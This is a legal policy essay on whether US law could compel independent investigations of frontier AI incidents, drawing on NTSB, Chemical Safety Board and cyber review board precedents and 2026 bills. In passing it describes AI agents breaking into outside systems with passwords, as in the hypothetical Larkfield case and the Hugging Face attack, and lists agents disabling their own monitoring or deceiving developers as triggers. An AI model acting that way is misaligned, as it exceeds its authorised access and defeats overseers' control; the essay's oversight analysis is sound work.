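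The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day may be a bigger problem, because the section on verification has no procedure for stopping them while a judge considers an objection. If Larkfield were large enough to fall under that section, and objected in good faith but lost after 30 days, it could owe $30 million. Government lawyers would point out that the Attorney General has to sue before collecting anything. A court might still decide that a chance to object is not much use when the possible fine grows each day.

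### Tying the inspection to an incident

Most of these cases concern routine inspections, where the danger is that officials will single out a business for no good reason. An incident review begins with an event the authority does not control, which should help the authority defend the review in court.

The nearest precedent may be *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules made railroads take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, including all fatal ones. The rules required neither a warrant nor suspicion of a particular worker. The Supreme Court upheld them, in part because they defined the triggering events narrowly and left little discretion over whom to test, and because traces of drugs and alcohol soon disappear from the body. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even though private railroads did the testing, because the government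 had required the tests. The amendment could likewise apply to government-required reviews by an independent verification organization.

A safer version of Larkfield's clause would borrow from all of these cases:

> After a reported loss of control, reviewers named by the authority may examine the logs, model versions and training records connected with the event. They must work during business hours and state in writing what they need. The licensee must preserve the material immediately. It may file an objection with an administrative judge within two days and owes no penalty until the judge has ruled.

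This version could be upheld even if a court decided that AI development was not closely regulated, because it gives Larkfield the prior review that the hotels lacked. It might add a few days' delay, which is probably acceptable in an inquiry that takes weeks, provided the duty to preserve evidence starts at once. The comparison with railroads is weaker for the later stages of a review. Taking a blood sample lasts minutes, while months of access to training records reveal far more about a company, so investigators might need a separate order for that access.

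### What drivers agree to

Every US state has an implied-consent law for drunk driving. A driver who refuses a test can lose their license, and prosecutors can often use the refusal as evidence.

North Dakota went further and made refusal a crime. It convicted Danny Birchfield, who had failed sobriety tests, for refusing a blood test. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It ruled that police may require a breath test without a warrant after a lawful drunk-driving arrest, but that they generally need a warrant or some other justification for a blood test. The state could not meet that requirement by treating every driver as having consented to a blood test and making refusal a crime. The Court said it was not questioning civil penalties for refusal, such as losing a license.

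Three years later, in *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, four justices wrote that the Court's decisions had never rested on the idea that implied-consent laws create actual consent to every search they authorize. Even under these laws, then, "consent" is largely a way of describing the consequences of refusal.

If Larkfield refused a review, an authority would have a stronger legal basis for suspending its permission to test agents than for prosecuting its executives. The authority might be able to suspend that permission before holding a hearing. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a 90-day license suspension, imposed without a prior hearing, for a Massachusetts driver who had refused a breath test, because the state offered a hearing promptly afterward. A court might demand stronger safeguards for a developer, since a suspension could cause it far greater losses than it would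 a driver.

The Court also distinguished breath tests from blood tests, worrying that police could keep a blood sample and learn much more from it than how drunk somebody was. A relevant section of Larkfield's logs is somewhat like a breath test, because most of what reviewers could learn from it would concern the question that prompted the search. A complete copy of the model and its training data is more like a blood sample, so reviewers would have a better claim to run the model on Larkfield's premises than to take a copy away.

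The comparison fails in two other respects. Police normally need good reason to suspect drunkenness before they can rely on a driver's implied consent, while a developer might have to admit reviewers after an accident that nobody blames on it. Drivers also use roads that the state provides, whereas Larkfield trains its models on its own computers and receives only permission from the government.

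### Conditions the government may not impose

A license can still be valuable enough that a developer will accept many conditions to get it. But under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to pressure someone into giving up a constitutional right, even if it could have withheld the benefit altogether.

In the classic case, *Frost & Frost Trucking Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1926), a California company hauled citrus fruit under a private contract. The state would not let it use the public highways for that business unless it accepted the duties of a common carrier, which has to serve the general public. The Supreme Court assumed that California could keep the company off the highways, but held that the state could not set this condition. The Court reasoned that if a state could make a company give up one constitutional right in return for a favor,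 it could make the company give up all of them.

Later courts have not applied that reasoning literally, which would make almost any inspection condition unlawful. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) shows a more workable approach for land. Coy Koontz wanted to build on part of his mostly wetland property in Florida. The water district would not approve the project unless he made it smaller or paid for work on public land miles away. The Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the effects of the development and roughly proportional to them.

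The Court developed this test for demands on property, and no single test covers every right, but similar ideas appear in *Birchfield*. There the Court considered a proposal that drivers could consent only to reasonable conditions, meaning conditions connected to driving, with penalties in proportion to the violation. It thought this standard differed little from the ordinary Fourth Amendment test of reasonableness.

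Under either approach, Larkfield's license could require access to the records of a break-in by its own agent, because that condition is directly connected to the danger that justifies licensing. A condition letting officials read all employees' private messages, or search for unrelated tax offenses, would be much harder to defend. A demand that Larkfield surrender its trade secrets raises separate questions about property. For searches, the doctrine largely returns to the original question, because whether a license condition stands will likely depend on whether the search it permits is reasonable.

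### Is it really consent?

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person can tacitly consent to a government's authority, even by traveling freely on its highways. David Hume replied that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

The philosopher A. John Simmons later set out conditions under which silence or conduct can count as consent. People must know that they are being asked, have a reasonable way to say no, and not suffer extremely harmful consequences if they refuse. Larkfield would easily meet the first condition, since its lawyers would have studied the license. The last is harder to meet, because if every frontier developer needs the same license, Larkfield can refuse inspection only by abandoning the business it was founded to pursue.

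This is a serious objection, but leaving an industry is far less severe than drowning. Larkfield could train smaller models or build products on another company's model. Its investors chose a risky field in the hope of large profits, while the sleeping man on the ship made no choice at all. Consent is also more plausible from a company that applies for a license under existing rules than from one that had already spent billions before the rules existed.

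Whether Larkfield consented depends largely on what it was entitled to do before it accepted the license. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive when refusing it would leave a person worse off than they have a right to be. By that test, "accept inspection or stop" is a threat if companies have a right to train frontier models without supervision, and an offer if the public may forbid an activity that could seriously harm others. Calling the arrangement consent does not tell us which is true. The argument for inspection has to rest on the danger, and once that argument is made well, the claim that Larkfield agreed adds little to it.

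### A signature on the application

A licensing authority could try to avoid the fiction of implied consent by making applicants sign an express consent. Accounting firms that audit US public companies already sign one when they register with their regulator. In its application, Larkfield might agree to preserve evidence, admit reviewers after a serious incident and make relevant staff available.

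Written consent would be better than inferred consent. The document would prove that Larkfield knew about the duty, identify the records it covered, and name an executive responsible for it. It could also settle practical details such as where reviewers would work and how they would protect the model weights.

Signing a license application does not prove that consent was freely given. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino*, harness-racing workers had signed license applications containing a waiver that let officials search them and their property at the track. The federal appeals court for New York refused to treat the waivers as valid consent to an unreasonable search, since the workers had to sign or give up their livelihoods. It accepted that racing was closely regulated but still held that officials could not search the workers' dormitory rooms without a warrant. A court might have less sympathy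 for a large company with expensive lawyers, and offices are less private than bedrooms, but the same reasoning would apply if a license clause went beyond what a reasonable statute could require.

Consent is also a weak basis in practice because a person who agrees to an ordinary search can usually change their mind before it ends. If Larkfield's duty came only from its agreement, the company might surrender its license when investigators got close to an embarrassing document and argue that it was no longer bound. The statute should therefore keep the duty in force for anything that happened while the company held the license. Larkfield's consent would also bind only Larkfield, so it could not authorize a search of an employee's own phone or of the supplier whose server the agent entered.

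### What implied consent adds to a statute

Without a statute, there is no license to accept, and doing business alone does not amount to consent. An authority also could not easily read an inspection power into a licensing law that did not mention one. In *Biswell*, the Court approved warrantless inspections where a statute "specifically authorized" them, and in *Colonnade* it did not let inspectors enter by force because Congress had not authorized it.

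Once a statute authorizes inspection, the license is useful mainly as notice. It helps show that Larkfield could not reasonably expect to keep its incident records private and that it knew what reviewers might ask for. That helps meet the third requirement in *Burger*, that a business know inspections will happen and what they are for. The license also lets the authority impose a civil penalty for refusal, as courts have long allowed for drivers.

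Neither use lets investigators enter by force. If Larkfield refused to admit them, the authority could suspend the company's agent testing that day and offer a prompt hearing. The safest way to get the logs over the company's objection would be to ask a judge for a warrant. Under *Barlow's*, the authority would not have to prove that Larkfield had broken any rule, and the judge could issue the warrant without hearing from the company first.

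## Could a statute compel review without any license?

Congress could require a frontier developer to submit to an incident review without requiring it to have a license. Congress already does this in transportation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issues no licenses, but it investigates accidents under powers set out in Title 49 of the US Code. Those powers apply to anyone with relevant evidence, including a parts supplier or a homeowner with wreckage in the yard, and do not depend on anyone's consent.

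Two other federal boards had less success. The Chemical Safety Board has similar powers but has sometimes struggled to use them. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel evidence, and it lost all its members in January 2025.

### How the NTSB investigates an accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The crew landed the plane safely, and nobody died.

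Under 49 CFR part 830, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. It must also report certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The NTSB investigates some near misses as well. In February 2023, a FedEx cargo plane came within 200 feet of a Southwest jet at Austin, Texas, and the board published a full report.

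The airline then had to preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents about the accident until the board released them. But the cockpit voice recording of the blowout was already lost, because the recorder kept only the latest two hours and nobody cut its power in time. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. Ezell and colleagues recommend that AI developers store complete logs by default, which would serve the same purpose.

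Under 49 U.S.C. 1134, an investigator who shows credentials and a written notice can enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies. The investigator can also inspect related records and facilities during reasonable hours, and the board can test the aircraft and its parts. An AI statute should have its own clause on testing, because a power to obtain documents might not let investigators rerun Larkfield's agent.

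Section 1113 lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The board often gets what it needs without going that far. Two months after the blowout, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had not named the 25 people on the factory team that handled the doors. Boeing supplied the names soon afterward, but it could find no record of who had removed the panel during earlier repairs, and the factory had recorded over its security footage.

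Boeing was also helping with the investigation. Under the NTSB's party system, the board invites organizations whose people or products were involved to send technical specialists. They collect facts under an NTSB investigator's direction and may propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the final analysis. A party cannot send a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Without the manufacturer, investigators might need months to understand an unfamiliar part. But the manufacturer has a lot to lose from the findings, and RAND researchers warned at the end of the 1990s that the stakes in lawsuits made this conflict of interest worse.

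A party that breaks the rules can lose its privileges but cannot end the investigation. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details, the NTSB cut off its access to investigative information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. In 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in California, and two years later it still published its findings about Tesla's driver-assistance system. OpenAI, by contrast, could have withdrawn its invitation to METR and Redwood at any time.

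The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, then opens its file of evidence to the public and votes on the probable cause. In June 2025, almost 18 months after the blowout, it found that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. An AI board would have no regulator like aviation's FAA to turn its recommendations into rules, so it would have to address most of them to developers and Congress.

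### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate accidental chemical releases. The Clean Air Act lets it issue subpoenas and enter facilities, but not fine or license anyone.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with subpoenas from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The board's statute covers releases from "stationary" sources, and Transocean argued that a floating rig was not one. A federal appeals court ruled for the board by two votes to one in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. A developer could similarly argue that an incident was not a "loss of control", a term the FRONTIER Act does not define.

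The board also lacked a dependable way to learn of accidents. The 1990 law required it to write a rule on how companies must report them, but the board did not issue one until 2020, after a federal judge ordered it to. Companies now have eight hours to report a release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage.

The Chemical Safety Board's survival depends on presidential appointments and yearly funding. For more than a year from May 2020, only one of its five seats was filled. The Trump administration proposed closing it in the 2026 budget, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work. Congress funded it anyway in January 2026.

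### A board that could only ask

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to review major cyber incidents, and PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes the NTSB as its model. But a president cannot grant subpoena power by executive order, so companies could decline to help the board. Its members were government officials and industry experts who served part-time.

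The board still produced one very critical report, on a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, later realized it lacked the evidence, and corrected the statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Outside review can therefore improve a company's account even without a subpoena. However, Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to cooperate because it sells a lot of software to the government.

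Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a software update. The board reviewed a different software flaw instead and never completed a SolarWinds review. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to write the board into law with a limited subpoena power. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs discussed the board's record at a hearing the following January, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Congress never passed such a law.

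In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had penetrated American telephone companies, and it never published a report on the breaches. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing new boards to do much the same work.

A statute would give an AI board more protection, though not complete protection. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the agency's subpoena power and the airlines' duty to preserve evidence continued because a president cannot repeal the NTSB's statute.

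### How courts limit subpoenas

An agency that issues an administrative subpoena does not enter the company's premises, and the company can usually take its objections to a judge before facing a penalty. Subpoenas therefore avoid most of the disputes about warrantless inspections.

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records that would show whether they were obeying federal wage law. They argued that the department first had to prove the law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a demand for records is not an actual search. The Fourth Amendment was satisfied if Congress had authorized the inquiry, the documents were relevant, and the demand was specific and not excessive. The department did not need probable cause to believe that anyone had broken the law.

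The Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier pricing order. The Court upheld the demand and wrote that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. These conditions suit incident review, since investigators may want to know why an agent misbehaved even if its developer broke no rule.

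*Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984) shows why a subpoena is easier to defend than an inspection. A federal official walked into the public lobby of a North Dakota motel and served a subpoena for its payroll records. The motel's owners relied on *Barlow's*, in which the Supreme Court had required a warrant for workplace inspections. The Court rejected the comparison because the official had not entered any private area and the motel could contest the subpoena before suffering a penalty, an opportunity the Los Angeles hotel owners in *Patel* lacked.

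Suppose an AI board subpoenaed Larkfield's logs from the night of the break-in, the training records of the model involved, and three months of staff messages about agents using passwords. If Larkfield objected, the board would have to ask a federal judge to enforce the subpoena. The board would probably win, because each item bears on a possible cause. A demand for every message about safety since Larkfield's founding would probably be too broad. Cost alone would seldom defeat a subpoena, since courts generally expect companies to bear some disruption.

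Judges sometimes refuse to enforce an agency's demand for information. In 2017 a federal appeals court declined to enforce one that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had sent to a college accreditor, because the bureau had described the purpose of its investigation too vaguely for the court to judge what was relevant. An AI board should therefore name the incident and the questions it wants to answer in any demand it issues.

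Customers' conversations may need stronger protection than a company's own records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location history from a phone company, even though the company held the records. A court could extend that reasoning to months of someone's private chats with an AI model. Logs of Larkfield's internal tests would raise this problem much less often.

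The main practical drawback is delay, as Transocean showed. Congress could limit the delay by requiring a court to hear objections within, say, two weeks. A subpoena also would not allow investigators to enter Larkfield's offices. The board would still need inspection powers or a warrant to do that.

### What the AI proposals would create

The federal body that Arnold and Llerena want would closely resemble the NTSB. According to Common Dreams, it could compel testimony and documents, would have the staff and resources to examine AI systems, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only on a clear trigger and would have to limit it to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information and give one agency priority, so that a developer did not face several overlapping investigations. Congress would need to draft the priority provision carefully,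 since it could delay a state attorney general investigating the same event for a different purpose.

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. The bill would create an independent five-member board with subpoena power and no regulatory role, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would investigate the organizational and technical causes of major cybersecurity incidents in civilian federal systems and in private systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure, and would publish its findings. It would also examine near misses and run a voluntary, anonymized system for reporting them.

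Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. The bill would create a board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to review major cyber incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A majority of the board's members would have to vote to open an investigation, and the board would have no enforcement power. The bill has rules on access to information, but press accounts do not mention subpoenas. Without subpoena power, the new board could have the same weakness as the Cyber Safety Review Board. It would also sit within Homeland Security, which dismissed that board's members. ExecutiveGov reports that the new board would have to publish its criteria for selecting incidents, which would make it harder to ignore a serious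 case for political reasons.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 that combined incident reporting and safety frameworks with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Their discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. These evaluators would know the company's systems and could notice an incident early. But, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, they would be poorly placed to lead an inquiry into a failure they had missed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect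 only after 18 months.

| Proposal | Trigger for outside work | Subpoena power | Near misses | Private experts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | Major cybersecurity incident | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Introduced in the Senate |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incident and a majority vote | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Introduced in the House |
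| SAFE AI Act | Planned deployment of a model | Not reported | Not reported | Government evaluators do the testing | Discussion draft |
| Arnold and Llerena | Serious AI incident that meets a clear trigger | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Published proposal |
| GovAI | Sufficiently serious incident or near miss | Not specified | Yes | Independent investigators | Policy recommendation |

A board on its own does not guarantee investigations. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Department of Commerce, with members chosen by several agencies. Its stated purpose, to address AI risks, is much broader than finding the cause of one incident.

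### Which incidents should trigger an investigation?

The two cyber boards could probably investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face, if they considered it major. They would be less suited to investigating a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or one that deceived its developer without breaking into anything.

A badly chosen exception can also exclude the event that prompted the law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it occurs outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system offered to third parties. The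 Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

Leaving the definition to an agency risks delay. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

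Aviation law avoids some of this trouble by listing specific events. An AI law could list an agent entering an outside system without permission, an agent disabling its own monitoring, someone copying model weights without authorization, and staff being unable to stop a running system. Larkfield would then have to report its break-in even though nobody misused the records. The board could decide from the initial facts whether to send investigators.

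### Should findings be usable for punishment?

Title 49 bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. But the board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports separately, so an injured passenger can use test results and hire an expert to draw conclusions from them. The bar also does not cover criminal trials or enforcement by a regulator. If the attorney general determines that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI leads the investigation.

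Under the same rule, the supplier whose records Larkfield's agent copied could not show a jury the board's conclusion about the cause. It could still obtain the logs from Larkfield, question the engineer under oath and use the published evidence to decide what to ask for. The supplier would lose little, and the board could state its conclusions without worrying that they would decide a lawsuit.

Accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. The first version leaves courts and regulators free to act on what the board discovers. The second could give a developer immunity for anything the board found first, which would be too generous.

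The argument for protection is that it helps people speak candidly. During the Boeing investigation, Homendy told senators that attention to individual workers' names could discourage employees from coming forward, and she promised to protect their identities.

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own mistakes. Air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark also made it an offense not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase. But the result suggests that a duty to report and protection for the person who reports can work together.

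American pilots' experience also suggests that it matters who receives a report. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the pilots who died. The FAA set up a reporting program the next year but soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the regulator that could punish them. The FAA waives penalties for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes.

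A safe harbor can also protect a company that deserves a penalty, and disclosure is much less useful if the company can use it to continue the dangerous conduct. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a voluntary disclosure program, that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying them. After other inspectors exposed the arrangement, Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

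Aviation's record may not transfer fully to AI. Pilots usually report their own errors and fear losing their licenses, while an AI engineer may be reporting a manager's decision and so needs protection from the employer at least as much as from the government. Anonymity is also harder because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model or the test might reveal the company. GovAI's suggestion to try safe harbors on a small scale is therefore sensible, because a trial could show whether developers report more, and earlier, before Congress permanently gives up any penalties.

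In the meantime, Congress could copy the rule that bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, and protect employees who give honest accounts. It should not protect logs and messages that a developer would have kept anyway, because ordinary litigation already makes those records less candid and penalties based on them are unlikely to add to that effect. Deleting evidence or lying to investigators should carry a heavier penalty than the incident itself. Otherwise, a developer might hide the cause and accept the smaller penalty.

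Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If victims did not have to prove carelessness, Larkfield would gain little in court by hiding why its agent broke in. But it would have more reason to hide the break-in itself, which is another argument for penalizing late reports.

### Prospects in Congress

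Bills introduced in 2026 expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but they will still need 60 Senate votes to end debate on most bills. President Trump could also veto a bill that passes, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has objected to anything that might hinder the industry. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override.

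A law creating an investigation board may be easier to pass than a licensing law, because the board would not stop anyone from releasing a model. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. He also suggests legislating through bills that Congress has to pass each year. The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, but without Markey's subpoena power its board would be of little use against an uncooperative developer.

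House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that it will use its members' contacts to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what developers choose to tell it.

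## Do speech, secrecy and self-incrimination rights limit compulsory review?

Even if a valid warrant or subpoena allows investigators to look for evidence, a developer could still raise other constitutional objections. These objections are weak when an investigator demands existing logs and keeps them confidential. They are stronger if the law makes a developer publish opinions about its own risks, lets officials publish its trade secrets, or allows a private body to punish it. Larkfield's employees can also refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, a right that Larkfield itself lacks.

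### When a required report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary.

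The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients injured by a contraceptive device would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It held that a state could require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

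*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to rely on. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 against the state. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that even factual statements fall outside the lenient test if the topic is disputed. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

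In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law that made large social media platforms report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The judges suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but this law also made them address politically charged categories that the state had chosen. That same year, the court blocked a law requiring online businesses to report on risks to children. It rejected California's argument that the First Amendment does not apply to confidential reports to government, so keeping reports confidential does not by itself defeat a First Amendment objection.

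### Reports to investigators and statements to the public

Confidential reporting is still much easier to defend than forced publication. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh (2025) upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons when they raise certain prices by 10% or more. She distinguished a report to a government agency from a message that a company must deliver to the public. She cited medical device makers' reports of adverse events as an example of ordinary reporting, and quoted another court's reference to accident reports by transport companies as another.

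Koh would have reserved strict scrutiny for reports that force a company to take a political or ideological position. Two other appeals courts had taken this approach, one to reports of cash payments and the other to investment managers' reports of their holdings. In her view, the social media law failed because it required companies to give opinions on fraught political questions. The panel did not need to adopt her approach because it found that Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that the companies' explanations of their pricing were not commercial speech and that the state could not compel them.

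Larkfield's logs from the night of the break-in already exist, so requiring Larkfield to hand them over would hardly compel speech. A written timeline would be new speech, but a factual account of its own agent's conduct resembles the accident reports that Koh mentions. Explaining why the agent used the password would involve more judgment. Larkfield could argue that having to say it had "lost control" would make it endorse the government's position in a heated debate about AI. The government could reply that Larkfield was explaining a particular failure and did not have to say anything about AI policy.

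Larkfield's strongest objection would be to a duty to publish a prediction of how likely its agents were to cause a catastrophe. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). The panel let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that a duty to publish climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional, because that duty called for predictive and subjective judgments. It also rejected a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers. By analogy, Larkfield would have a stronger objection to reporting on agents its customers ran independently than to reporting on agents it ran itself.

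### The current challenge to an AI transparency law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends such laws on the ground that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

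In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare AI models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited the recent drug-pricing and climate decisions.

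The Supreme Court could still change these rules. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision, and on June 22 it invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, reads the invitation as a sign of interest because the Court makes only about a dozen such requests a term. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes laws of this kind. The AI developer xAI has filed a brief supporting the companies, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). If the companies won a broad ruling, requirements to report incidents to government might also face a tougher legal test.

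To lower the risk, Congress could have investigators write the findings and the government publish them. In a 1988 case about professional fundraisers, the Supreme Court wrote that a state could publish the financial forms they filed, which would be less of a burden than making them disclose their fees while asking for donations. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, is riskier because it would require a very large developer to post its verifier's report on its own website, with a summary of the findings. If the Under Secretary posted the redacted report instead, the public would learn the same facts, and the developer would not have to summarize criticism it disputed. Any questions the developer must answer should be about the facts of the incident, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend for disclosure laws generally.

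### Trade secrets and the pesticide cases

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

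The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that a company marked as secret, so revealing that material could be a taking. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew what the agency might do with new data. The Court wrote that submitting data on those terms, in exchange for the advantages of registration, "can hardly be called a taking."

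*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that reasoning. To support raisin prices, a federal program required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season. Marvin and Laura Horne turned away the trucks sent to collect their raisins. The government then demanded about $480,000 for the missing raisins and more than $200,000 as a penalty. It argued that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and could have sold their grapes for another use. The Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes, holding that selling produce was not a special government benefit, so growers did not have to give up their property to sell it.

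The Court distinguished *Monsanto* by pointing out that pesticides are dangerous, whereas raisins are a healthy snack.

### Is frontier AI more like pesticides or raisins?

Training a model is an ordinary liberty in the United States today, since nobody needs federal permission to do it. A developer could argue that requiring a license would not turn that liberty into a government "benefit." If Congress could do that to any lawful business, the Hornes' victory would mean very little. Larkfield also buys its own chips and electricity.

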